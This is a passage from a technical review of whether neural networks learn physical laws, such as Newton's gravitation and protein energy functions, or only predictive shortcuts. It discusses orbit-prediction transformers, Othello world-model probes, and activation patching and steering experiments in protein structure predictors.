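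Landau and Keren think the evidence supports a weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. To support a stronger claim, they would look at what a model's internal states do. Some philosophers hold that what a state represents depends on its function, which in living things usually means a function that evolution selected. Nicholas Shea's account also allows functions that arise through learning, so it can apply to a trained network. A state could count as representing energy if later parts of the network use it as information about energy, and if that use explains the network's successes. Testing this would require interventions such as activation patching, which Lu and colleagues used on folding models.

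*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) demonstrates the difference on a small scale. The researchers tested proposed maps from one model's representations to another's, including control maps with no real correspondence behind them. They first accepted a map if it reconstructed unseen representations well or if the two models had a CKA score above 0.5. For ESM-2, a family of protein language models, 12 of 15 controls met this criterion. CKA compares the two sets of representations without using the map, so it cannot show that a map is wrong. When the researchers also intervened on the representations and checked how the predictions for hidden amino acids changed, they rejected all 15 controls.

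## The case that accurate prediction does not require learning physical laws

Two models can predict equally well from very different knowledge. For example, in the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that every planet travels along an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, speeds up as it nears the Sun, and has an orbital period that depends in a fixed way on the size of its orbit. Astronomers could use these rules to predict where Mars would be years ahead. But the rules did not explain why the orbits are ellipses, and they applied only to orbits.

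In 1687 Isaac Newton published a law for the force that pulls any two bodies together:

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Kepler's rules follow from this law, and so do the tides, the paths of cannonballs and the small disturbances that planets cause in one another's orbits.

Someone who knows only Kepler's rules can predict the position of a single planet circling a star as well as someone who knows Newton's law, but only the second person can work out how hard the star pulls on the planet. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested for this difference in AI by training a network to predict orbits, then checking whether it could work out forces from a few examples. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa explains that the researchers were asking whether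 models have moved from Kepler to Newton so far, not whether they ever could.

### The inductive bias probe

A physicist who knows the law of gravity needs very few measurements to work out the remaining forces in an orbit. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a model that has learned a law should likewise have an inductive bias towards it, and generalise from a few examples in line with the law. Their inductive bias probe uses many small artificial datasets in which the output depends only on the true state of the system. They fine-tune (briefly train further) a separate copy of the trained model on each dataset, then compare the copies' predictions for new inputs.

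The simplest version has a finite number of states and outputs of 0 or 1. In a board game, for instance, an input is a sequence of moves and its state is the resulting board. For each dataset, the researchers randomly assign 0 or 1 to every state. If φ(x) is the state that input x leads to, and m_D(x) is the prediction for x after fine-tuning on dataset D, the two scores are

R-IB = P[m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given φ(x) = φ(x′)]

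D-IB = 1 − P[m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)]

where P is the proportion over all datasets and pairs of inputs. R-IB measures whether the model respects states, by treating inputs in the same state alike. D-IB measures whether it distinguishes them, by treating inputs in different states differently.

Suppose inputs 1 and 2 lead to state A and inputs 3 and 4 lead to state B, but the model wrongly groups input 3 with state A. Its predictions on four datasets, one for each way to assign the outputs, would be:

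| Outputs assigned to A and B | Input 1 (A) | Input 2 (A) | Input 3 (B) | Input 4 (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Inputs 1 and 2 match in all four datasets, while inputs 3 and 4 match in only two, so R-IB is 6/8 = 0.75. Twelve of the sixteen comparisons between an input in A and an input in B match, so D-IB is 1 − 12/16 = 0.25. Even a perfect model would have a D-IB of 0.5, because the two states receive the same output half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, which would make both scores 0.5 here. A model that always predicted 0 would have a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of 0, so neither score means much on its own.

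Orbits have infinitely many states, so the general version measures how well the output for one input predicts the output for another:

I(x, x′) = −min_h E_D[ℓ(h(m_D(x)), m_D(x′))]

E_D is the average over datasets, ℓ is a measure of error, and h is any function from a chosen set. For orbits, h leaves the prediction unchanged and ℓ is the squared difference, so I is close to 0 if the fine-tuned copies consistently give x and x′ similar outputs. The researchers also calculate I for an "oracle", a simple predictor that receives the true state. A model that generalises from the true state should have values close to the oracle's.

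### A network that predicts orbits but not forces

Vafa and colleagues trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the design behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. They divided the range from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun) into 7,000 bins and recorded each coordinate as a token, the unit a transformer reads and predicts. The training data totaled 20 billion tokens.

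The network predicted planets' positions in solar systems outside its training data with an R² above 0.9999, meaning that its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. One step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that repeats the planet's last position. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

The network did much worse on the inductive bias probe. The researchers fine-tuned copies of it on 100 datasets of 100 examples each, whose outputs were a simple function of the planet's relative position, velocity and mass. The copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

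They then fine-tuned the network to predict the forces on the planets of our own solar system, using 1 per cent of the true forces as examples. Its predictions for the rest were poor in both size and direction. Next they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems and ran a symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on its predictions. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). The same search on the oracle's predictions returned Newton's law every time.

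The five formulas are weaker evidence than they seem. They all describe the predictions of one fine-tuned network, each based on a different random sample of 1,000 points, and those predictions can't follow five laws at once. If no short formula fits the predictions, symbolic regression is likely to return a different bad formula for each sample. The experiment still shows a clear failure, because the predictions followed no simple law.

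Missing information about mass is unlikely to be the main cause of the network's errors. A planet's own mass barely affects its path around a much heavier star, so the network could not infer it from the orbit, while the oracle received it as an input. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by adding two labelled points from each test orbit to the fine-tuning data, since only the distance changes within an orbit. They also trained a second network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion reveals both masses, but symbolic regression on its predictions still gave a wrong law, F ∝ m₁/eʳ. In the test on our solar system, they had rescaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which makes the masses irrelevant.

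The paper also tests three language models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the strength at the other 440. The prompt mentioned a planet orbiting the Sun but didn't identify these values as forces. Most of the predictions were poor, although the models' training data included many explanations of Newton's law. The test covered only five solar systems, and the much stronger models of 2026 might do better. It also measures whether a model recognises unlabelled numbers as forces, which is a different skill from calculating a force when asked.

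### Board games and legal moves

Vafa and colleagues ran the probe on two systems with a finite number of states. In the lattice problem, a marker moves left, moves right or stays still on a line of up to five positions, and the state is its current position. In Othello, two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip each other's discs, and the state is the whole board. The transformer reads the moves so far and predicts a legal next move. After training, its top prediction was legal every time on the lattice and 99.9 per cent of the time in Othello.

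The researchers compared this pretrained transformer with an identical one that started from random weights:

| Test | Random start | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice with five positions, R-IB | 0.268 | 0.483 |
| Lattice with five positions, D-IB | 0.742 | 0.677 |
| Othello, R-IB | 0.708 | 0.703 |
| Othello, D-IB | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Othello, accuracy on which colour has more discs | 0.754 | 0.956 |
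| Othello, accuracy on which half of the board has more black discs | 0.855 | 0.965 |

Learning to play Othello did not improve either of the transformer's probe scores. On the lattice, an LSTM did much better than the transformer, with an R-IB of 0.782 and a D-IB of 0.921. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a sequence one step at a time. All the networks did well when the lattice had two positions and got worse as the number of positions grew.

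However, pretraining considerably improved the transformer's accuracy on both of those tasks, which require information about the board. What it had learned from predicting moves therefore did transfer, even though its probe scores were no better than those of an untrained network. Vafa and colleagues report that better probe scores went with better transfer across the networks they tested, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97, but the relationship is reversed for the two transformers.

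When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to reproduce the board, it often got some squares wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. To test this more generally, they split the D-IB score by whether two different boards allowed the same next moves. The pretrained transformer scored 0.458 when they did and 0.625 when they didn't, so it was more likely to confuse boards that require the same prediction. The other four architectures showed the same pattern.

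Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trace this to how such networks learn. If a square affects which moves are legal now, a network that misrepresents it will make a worse prediction immediately, and training corrects the error directly. If the square only matters later, the correction comes indirectly, through later predictions that draw on the earlier internal state and because the network uses the same parameters at every point in the game. When Rofin and colleagues measured how much each signal contributed during training, the direct signal clearly helped the network represent squares that affected the next move. For the other squares, they couldn't distinguish the direct signal's effect from zero.

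The same reasoning may apply to orbits. A small planet's mass has no noticeable effect on its next position or any later one, so learning to represent the mass would barely improve the network's predictions.

Networks trained on Othello had been a standard example of learning a world model, an internal account of a system's states and how they determine what is observed. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues recovered the state of the board from such a network's activations. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that a linear probe could do this if it classified each disc as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeats both tests and reports accuracies of 0.986 for the player-based labels and 0.745 for black and white. The second figure is no higher than you would expect from a probe that had learned only which squares were occupied.

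The evidence on whether such networks use the board they encode is mixed. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reviews experiments in which researchers edited the encoded board and the predicted moves changed accordingly. But *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) reports that the directions that matter to a board probe are almost perpendicular to those that matter to the next move, which suggests only a weak connection between the two. These findings could all be true if a network encodes nearly the whole board, relies mostly on the parts that decide the next move, and uses cruder groupings when it learns a new task from a hundred examples.

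### Bins, growing errors and long memory

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that Vafa's network failed because of its design. The simplest of the three problems they identify is that the network divides coordinates into bins and treats each bin as a separate token. A transformer stores a list of numbers for every token, and these lists start out random, so the network has to learn from data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. A linear probe fitted to the lists in Vafa's trained network recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurry clouds. A network that can't represent distance accurately is unlikely to represent a force that depends on the square of the distance.

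To see how the number of bins matters, they trained small networks on simple waves and measured how well the learned lists matched the true positions. The error followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33/D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map. With 7,000 bins, the benefit of more data shrank at large scales, while cutting the number to 128 improved the map dramatically.

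Vafa and colleagues had also tried using the coordinates themselves, without bins, and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues attribute this to accumulating errors. To predict many steps ahead, a network takes its own outputs as inputs, so small mistakes grow until the predicted planet crashes into the star or flies away. Bins limit these errors because each prediction must be one of a fixed set of values. Liu and colleagues kept the coordinates continuous and added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to correct for mistakes. With the best settings for each method, networks that used continuous coordinates were more accurate than networks with bins at every dataset size they tried.

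These changes made the predictions better, but the network still fitted ellipses. The remaining factor was the context, the number of past positions the network can use. To see why it matters, write r(t) for the planet's position, v(t) for its velocity and a(t) for its acceleration. Over a short time Δt,

r(t + Δt) ≈ r(t) + v(t)Δt + ½a(t)Δt²

r(t − Δt) ≈ r(t) − v(t)Δt + ½a(t)Δt²

Adding the two lines cancels the velocity, and rearranging gives

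r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

The next position therefore depends on the last two positions and the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network given just those two positions only has to work out the acceleration.

Suppose a planet moves in a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where the star's pull at that distance is also 1, and Δt is 0.2. If the planet is now at (1, 0), it was at (0.980, −0.199) one step ago, and its acceleration is (−1, 0). The formula gives its next position as (2 − 0.980 − 0.04, 0.199) = (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

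A network with a context of 100 positions can instead find the ellipse that fits all of them and continue along it, without calculating a force at any point. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for both forces and properties of the ellipse. For the ellipse, they probed its long and short axes and the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, an arrow that shows which way the orbit points and how elongated it is.

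| Context | Force, R² | Ellipse parameters, R² | Error when predicting many steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | higher |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | lower |

As the context increased from 2 to 100 points, the networks steadily shifted from calculating forces, as Newton did, toward fitting an ellipse to the orbit, as Kepler did. Fitting an ellipse also predicts better here because, as Liu and colleagues explain, a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two.

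The derivation also shows how the bins in Vafa's data, each 0.0143 AU wide, would have obscured the force. With observations a week apart, a(t)Δt² is about one bin (0.0145 AU) for the Earth and about a twenty-seventh of a bin for Jupiter. A network can't recover such small changes from consecutive binned positions and has to use a longer stretch of the orbit. Half of Vafa's sequences had observations six months apart, which makes the term much larger, but in six months the Earth travels halfway around the Sun, so the approximation no longer holds.

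### How far the reply answers the original finding

Liu and colleagues identify real defects in the original network, but their experiment is easier because every planet in it orbits a star of the same mass, so the acceleration depends only on the planet's position. In Vafa's main data, the stars ranged from half to five times the mass of the Sun. In the example above, a star twice as heavy would move the planet from the same two positions to (0.940, 0.199) instead of (0.980, 0.199). A network that sees only two positions can't infer the star's mass, because it needs at least a third to measure the acceleration. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a short context would lead a network to learn the full law, in which the force depends on mass as well as distance.

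The two teams also tested different things. Liu and colleagues checked whether force is readable from the network's internal numbers, while Vafa and colleagues checked whether the network could use a few examples to predict forces. With a context of two positions, a readable force is less impressive than it sounds. If the internal numbers contain the two input positions and an accurate prediction of the next one, the acceleration is (prediction − 2r(t) + r(t − Δt))/Δt², a linear combination of the three, so a linear probe should be able to find it in any accurate two-position network. Liu and colleagues did not fine-tune their network on forces, so they haven't shown that it would pass the test that Vafa and colleagues' network failed.

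The results partly support the original claim. When a network had plenty of context, as most transformers do, it predicted orbits accurately and tended to represent them without forces. But the results challenge the conclusion that such a network has learned only a collection of unreliable shortcuts, because ellipse parameters with an R² of 0.998 are a compact and correct description of an orbit.

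An older result also supports the view that design matters. In 2023 Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a graph network, which computes an interaction for every pair of bodies, on thirty years of real motion in the solar system. They had built Newton's laws of motion into the network, so it only had to learn the masses and how the force depends on distance. Symbolic regression on the learned force gave the law of gravitation. This shows that a network can recover the law from data if its designers build in the assumption that forces act between pairs of bodies, an assumption that is a large part of what Newton had to discover.

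### Later tests of the orbit network

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the adaptation test damages what it is meant to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size. When they left the network unchanged and fitted a linear probe to one of its later layers, the probe's force predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces on 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits. A linear probe on the raw coordinates reached only 0.45, so the network's processing accounted for much of the first probe's accuracy. After they fine-tuned the whole network on forces, as Vafa and colleagues had, the correlation fell to 0.05, although it varied widely between test sets.

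Internò and colleagues found a likely reason in the fine-tuning data, where every star had the same mass as the Sun. A network can fit such uniform examples with shortcuts, and training then overwrites parts it needs for more varied orbits. Speed and distance became harder to read from the neurons that changed most, but mass didn't. They call this erasure, but the correlations fell by only about 0.15, so "weakening" would be more accurate.

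This is the strongest challenge to Vafa's conclusion. Fitting a linear probe is a mild form of adaptation, and the probe's success on unfamiliar orbits counts as some transfer. But a correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of about 0.83, and the average error was 24.5 per cent. The formula that Internò and colleagues extracted contains a 1/r² term plus a remainder involving the star's mass, whereas in Newton's law the masses multiply 1/r². The network encoded an approximation of the force that was less precise than the one in Liu's two-position network.

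Fine-tuning can also make a network appear to have learned dynamics that it hadn't. Internò and colleagues found that networks had failed to learn the dynamics of simulated supernovae. Probes could recover almost nothing from these networks, yet full fine-tuning produced a correlation of 0.71. Comparing the results with those of a randomly initialised network, as Vafa's Othello experiments did, guards against this error.

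Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, with 7,000 bins and a long context but only 100,000 training orbits. They fine-tuned the networks on 25 forces per orbit and measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true force directions, which is 1 for a perfect match and averages 0 for random guesses. The plain network scored 0.337, about what it would score if every prediction were 70 degrees off. A version that used positions relative to the star and learned to predict how its own internal state would change as the planet moved scored 0.544. The better design helped in 13 of 16 cases, but these figures come from a single pretraining run of each network, and 0.544 is still far below the 1 that a network would score if it always predicted a force pointing towards the star.

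Christou and colleagues' forecasts also became more accurate but less physically consistent when they added a component that calculates how the bodies move relative to one another. The squared error in predicted positions fell by more than two thirds. On a real orbit, angular momentum, which combines a planet's mass, speed and distance from the star, stays constant. In the predicted orbits, its drift rose from 0.45 to 0.61 on their scale.

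One recent success fits Liu's description of these models better than a Newtonian one. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) describes a model trained on simulated positions and velocities, without any physical labels. The model's internal frequencies scale as a^−1.4991, where a is half the long axis of the orbit's ellipse. Kepler's third law gives a^−1.5. The match with Kepler's law is very close, but any model that gets the period of each orbit right will reproduce this relationship, because the orbits in the data obey it.

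### Is an ellipse the wrong answer?

Whether fitting ellipses counts as a failure depends on what a network could have learned from its training data. For one planet and one star, Kepler's and Newton's descriptions agree exactly. An inverse-square force produces elliptical orbits, and from an ellipse and the planet's timing along it you can calculate the acceleration at every point. Vafa and colleagues left out the pull between planets and generated their orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at any time. Learning forces instead of ellipses would therefore not have improved a network's predictions on the training data.

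In the 2026 blog post *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu argues that a transformer that predicts planetary motion without learning Newton's laws still has a valid world model, though not the one physicists prefer. People, similarly, catch balls without solving equations of motion. If the only task is to predict planetary motion, several different models may work equally well. Choosing between them requires more varied tasks, such as predicting chaotic motion, where Newton's law still applies but an ellipse is useless.

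Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, also allows for this kind of partial success, because the paper treats understanding as a matter of degree. It says a system understands a property if its internal model captures real regularities, connects reliably to what it describes and supports good predictions. Freeborn thinks that deep learning systems often meet this standard, but that their understanding is fractured into many pieces that each work locally instead of following from a few general principles. A network that predicts orbits by fitting ellipses would understand orbits in this sense without understanding gravity.

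Liu's argument is convincing about prediction, but it doesn't show that the two descriptions are equally useful. Scientists usually want a model to help with questions its training data didn't cover. If the star's mass doubled, the Keplerian network would still predict the old ellipse, while a Newtonian network given the new mass would predict that the planet's path immediately bends inward. Researchers have tested protein structure predictors in a similar way, altering the chemistry to see whether the predicted structure changes.

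Christou and colleagues ran a similar test on orbits. They fine-tuned their networks on forces, then applied the networks without further training to new orbits around stars of twice the mass. The average cosine, which measures agreement in direction, fell from 0.337 to 0.271 for the plain network and from 0.544 to 0.413 for the better one. Doubling a star's mass changes the strength of its pull but not the direction, so a network that had learned Newton's law should have scored the same on both sets of orbits.

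## What is computed inside protein structure predictors

For proteins, the counterpart of Newton's law would be an energy function, which gives the energy of every shape a protein chain can take. According to Anfinsen's principle, a protein settles into the shape with the lowest free energy. A model that had learned the energy function could therefore, in theory, predict a protein's structure from its sequence alone, without evolutionary data from related proteins.

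### The learned energy function argument

*State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* (Roney and Ovchinnikov, 2022) argues that AlphaFold 2 has learned an approximate energy function. In this account, the alignment of related sequences brings the network close to the right shape, so it avoids Levinthal's problem of having too many possible shapes to search. The later stages then adjust the shape to lower its learned energy. If this is right, the network should be able to score a finished shape without an alignment.

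They tested this on 133 proteins, each with thousands of decoys, computer-generated structures of varying quality. They gave AlphaFold 2 a protein's sequence and one decoy as a template, hid the decoy's own sequence and most of its side chains, and calculated

score = pLDDT × pTM × TM(decoy, output)

The first two terms are the network's confidence in the local detail and overall shape of its output. TM measures how similar two structures are, with 1 for a perfect match, and it lowers the score if the output differs from the decoy.

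The rank correlation between this score and the decoys' true quality averaged 0.925, compared with 0.831 for DeepAccNet, a network built for the task, and 0.760 for the hand-designed energy function of the program Rosetta. Yet without a template or an alignment, AlphaFold 2 predicted the same proteins badly, with an average TM of 0.408, so it could identify good structures that it couldn't find itself. Many of the 133 structures were probably in its training data, but the score also beat every rival method on the CASP14 targets, which were not in that data.

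Roney and Ovchinnikov used "energy" loosely, to mean a function that is best near the real structure and roughly tracks how likely a sequence is to adopt a shape. They said it was not a literal free energy. A real energy function would also have to rank two correct structures against each other. *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues, 2024) tested this on fold-switching proteins, which have two very different stable shapes. The same method ranked the more stable shape higher 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance. This test is demanding because the two shapes are usually much closer in energy than a real structure and a bad decoy, so a crude energy function could fail it and still rank decoys well.

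Chakravarty and colleagues' evidence of memorization is harder to reconcile with the energy argument. One end of RfaH, a bacterial protein, forms a bundle of helices in the full protein but a sheet on its own. When they gave AlphaFold 2 only the sequence of that end, without an alignment or recycling, it predicted helices in all 25 attempts. The helical shape was probably in the training data, and an accurate energy function would have favoured the sheet. They also tested proteins that switch between two shapes. About 280,000 predictions from several versions of AlphaFold captured both shapes of 32 of the 92 proteins that were probably in the training data. A similar number of predictions captured both shapes of only one of the seven that weren't.

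Walker, Fujimura and colleagues (2025), in *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins*, argue that AlphaFold learned an energy function that is accurate near stable structures and wrong elsewhere. For LC8, a small protein that binds many partners, AlphaFold's confidence correlated with measured binding strength within some groups of similar partners but not across all partners. This could happen if the function's errors differed between groups. Walker and colleagues then judged how likely nine such observations would be under each hypothesis, and calculated odds of about 400 million to one (86 decibels) in favour of an inaccurate energy function over pure memorization. Those odds are not credible, because the likelihoods are personal judgements and several of the observations come from the same correlations. The idea is reasonable, but evidence from one binding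 protein can't establish it.

Mehta (2026), in *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes*, looked for an energy landscape in AlphaFold2 by weakening and slightly blurring its trained weights. As the changes reached more of the network's blocks, the contacts in ubiquitin, a small and very stable protein, broke in the order known from unfolding experiments. Random noise of the same size produced broken chains instead. Mehta tested only two other proteins, and neither gave such a match. The second shape of KaiB, a fold switcher, never appeared, and five versions of the network gave five different results for α-synuclein, which has no fixed shape. Mehta also cut the alignments from the usual 512 main and 5,120 extra sequences to 64 of each to make the weights matter more, and left open what happens with full alignments.

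### Turning helices into hairpins

All of these studies infer the computation from the network's outputs, but Lu and colleagues intervened partway through the computation. They studied three predictors, ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1. Each keeps a sequence representation, with one list of numbers per residue, and a pair representation like AlphaFold 2's. A stack of blocks called the trunk refines both, and a final module converts the result into coordinates.

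The team chose 100 helical proteins and 100 proteins with hairpins as targets. For each helical or hairpin region in a target, they took ten donor proteins with the opposite shape and copied the donor's internal states for 15 to 20 residues into ESMFold's run on the target, for about 10,000 trials in total. When they replaced both representations in every block, about 40 per cent of the targets took on the donor's shape in that stretch. Pasting the donor's amino acids into the target's sequence before running ESMFold worked less often, so the copied states contain more than the residues' identities.

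They then took the roughly 4,000 successful cases and patched one representation in one block at a time. The table gives the success rate, in per cent, at the best of the first twelve blocks ("early") and the best of the last twelve ("late").

| Model | Sequence, early | Sequence, late | Pair, early | Pair, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESMFold | 40.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 25.0 |
| OpenFold | 40.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 34.2 |
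| Boltz-1 | 8.7 | 0.0 | 30.3 | 35.4 |

In ESMFold and OpenFold, the information that determines whether the model predicts a helix or a hairpin is in the sequence representation at first and in the pair representation later. The pattern is the same when all trials are counted instead of only the successful ones, though the rates are lower. Boltz-1 differs because it passes information from sequence to pairs only in its first four blocks, so the pair representation matters almost from the start.

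In ESMFold, the transfer from sequence to pairs begins with

φᵢⱼ = [uᵢ ⊙ vⱼ ; uᵢ − vⱼ]

where uᵢ and vⱼ are linear transformations of the numbers for residues i and j, ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry, and the semicolon joins the two lists. Suppose one entry held a residue's charge, +1 or −1. The product would be −1 for opposite charges and +1 for like charges, which is all a network needs to tell pairs that attract from pairs that repel. When Lu and colleagues switched this transfer off in the early blocks, patching the sequence representation produced almost no hairpins. Switching it off after block 12 made no difference.

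The same order of events held for larger structures. In one test the team patched pairs of segments a median of 132 residues apart along the chain. Copying pair states from a donor in which the segments touch brought them together in 46 to 73 per cent of cases, depending on the model, compared with 6 to 9 per cent for random changes of the same size. Patching every block worked less often in long proteins, with the success rate falling from around 40 per cent in the shortest group to around 26 per cent in the group with 801 to 1,000 residues.

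### Steering charge and hydrophobicity

To find out what chemical information the early blocks transfer, Lu and colleagues used the charge direction described earlier, the difference between the average states of positive and negative residues. They added this direction to one of two neighbouring helices joined by a turn and subtracted it from the other, without changing the amino acid sequence. At the blocks where this worked best, it turned the helices into a hairpin in 20 per cent of cases in ESMFold and OpenFold and 8 per cent in Boltz-1. Random directions of matched size and variance had a median peak effect of at most 0.2 per cent.

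In ESMFold, steering both strands of an existing hairpin towards the same charge, positive or negative, pushed them about 10 ångströms apart, while steering helices towards opposite charges drew them closer together. In small proteins, once the steering passed a threshold, the strands moved further as it grew stronger.

The team repeated the experiment with hydrophobicity, the tendency of some residues to avoid water and end up buried inside the protein. They built this direction from uncharged residues only, so that it couldn't be charge under another name. Many helices have a hydrophobic side facing the protein's core and a polar side facing the water. In 500 such targets, Lu and colleagues steered each side towards the character of the other:

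| Model | Hydrophobic side exposed to water, before and after | Polar side exposed to water, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ESMFold | 23% → 66% | 49% → 26% |
| OpenFold | 23% → 62% | 49% → 22% |
| Boltz-1 | 23% → 47% | 49% → 17% |

The helices had in effect rolled over. Steering in late blocks or in random directions produced no consistent reversal. The two chemical directions cause different changes, each the kind a chemist would expect, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation.

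It is less certain that the first direction represents charge itself. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that it may include properties correlated with charge, and positive residues differ from negative ones in other ways, such as the length of their side chains. Electrical attraction would explain why two helices approach each other, but it would not alone explain why they turn into strands. The altered structures were also often poor, and in ESMFold 28 per cent of the charge-steered predictions had a broken chain.

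Still, steering a network is a much stricter test than reading a quantity from it, as a second study of Boltz-1 shows. In *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1's trunk-diffusion boundary*, Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to identify residues in helices, strands and coil (residues in neither), then added each probe's direction to the sequence representation. The helix direction increased the share of residues in helices by 3.9 percentage points, and the coil direction increased the share in coil by 6.1 points. The strand direction identified strands well, with an F1 score of 0.78 out of 1, but adding it at any of 13 depths produced almost no extra strands.

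The likely reason is again that information flows only one way in Boltz-1. Strands form in pairs, so the information that matters is probably in the pair representation, which a change to the sequence representation can no longer reach. This would explain why Lu and colleagues could create hairpins in the same model by changing the pair representation. Removing the helix or coil direction had almost no effect either, so a direction can influence the result without being necessary for it. Other directions may carry the same information.

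### Distances in the later blocks

By the late blocks, a linear probe can read the distance between two residues from the pair representation with an R² of about 0.9. Training directly rewards encoding these distances, so steering gives better evidence. Lu and colleagues moved the pair states of two segments along the probe's direction towards shorter distances. Hairpins formed in 16 to 18 per cent of cases, mostly when the change was in the middle or late blocks. Moving the states the other way increased the distances by an average of 10.9 ångströms, compared with 0.2 for a random direction.

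Scaling the whole pair representation up or down just before the final module made the predicted protein expand or shrink, while scaling the sequence representation had almost no effect. Charge also became somewhat harder to read from the pair representation in the last dozen or so blocks. Jedryszek and colleagues found that this decline continues in Boltz-1's final module, where helices and strands remain as readable as before but the F1 score for amino acid identity falls from 1.00 to 0.66. The final module may still use the chemical information, since it receives the trunk's output throughout.

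### What the trunk adds to a language model

ESMFold starts from ESM-2, a language model trained to fill in hidden residues in natural protein sequences, so its trunk could have inherited some of its contents from ESM-2. Researchers had already used sparse autoencoders to find features in ESM-2 that match known structural motifs and functional sites. *Towards Interpretable Structure Prediction With Multiscale Sparse Autoencoders* (Parsan, Yang and Yang, 2025) extended this to the three-billion-parameter version that feeds ESMFold. But a language model has no pair representation, and none of this work covered the trunk.

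*Structure, Not Sequence* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained sparse autoencoders on both representations at five depths of the trunk. It then compared probes that used only the language model's states with probes that also used the trunk's features. The score below is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

| What the probe predicts | Language model only | With trunk features |
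|---|---|---|
| Whether two residues touch | 0.636 | 0.954 |
| Whether two positions continue a pairing of strands | 0.644 | 0.853 |
| Whether paired strands run in the same direction | 0.873 | 0.959 |
| Whether a residue is in an active site | 0.978 | 0.984 |
| Whether a residue is buried | 0.827 | 0.827 |

Shuffling the trunk features changed the scores by no more than 0.010. The trunk therefore adds information about relations between residues, but almost nothing about individual residues. The result for strand direction is the most informative. Strands that run in the same direction and strands that run in opposite directions are almost equally far apart, and distance alone scores 0.511, so the trunk must encode more about the arrangement than the distances between neighbours.

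A language model then labelled 8,567 of the features, classing 91 per cent of those in the pair representation as geometric, compared with 57 per cent in the sequence representation. To test whether features influence one another, Liu and colleagues deleted one feature and measured the change in a later feature that seemed to depend on it. The effect was 1.42 times that of a control in the sequence representation and 1.64 times in the pair representation. The ratios are modest, but the control was strict because it matched the deletion in both size and alignment with the later feature.

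About 73 per cent of the links between features fit known biochemistry. For example, the link from leucine to contacts between distant parts of the chain fits because leucine tends to be buried inside the protein, where such contacts occur. Another link, from glycine and histidine to disulfide bonds, does not fit, since only cysteine can form those bonds. But a chemical reason is easy to find for many pairs of labels, so the deletions are better evidence.

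The study also shows how easily a feature can be misinterpreted. One feature seemed to detect the places where cells attach sugars to a protein, with a score of 0.950. These sugars attach to asparagine, and the score fell to 0.563 when the study compared asparagines only with other asparagines, so the feature had mostly been detecting asparagine. The features also contained little usable information about energy. They barely beat chance at predicting how mutations change a protein's stability once the test proteins were separate from the training proteins.

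Features found in Boltz-2, a co-folding model that also estimates how strongly small molecules bind, look more promising on that point. *PairSAE* (Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) predicted Boltz-2's binding estimates from 291 features with an R² of 0.528. But these estimates are the model's own outputs, not measurements, and the paper didn't test whether altering the features would change them.

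### Exchanging states between models

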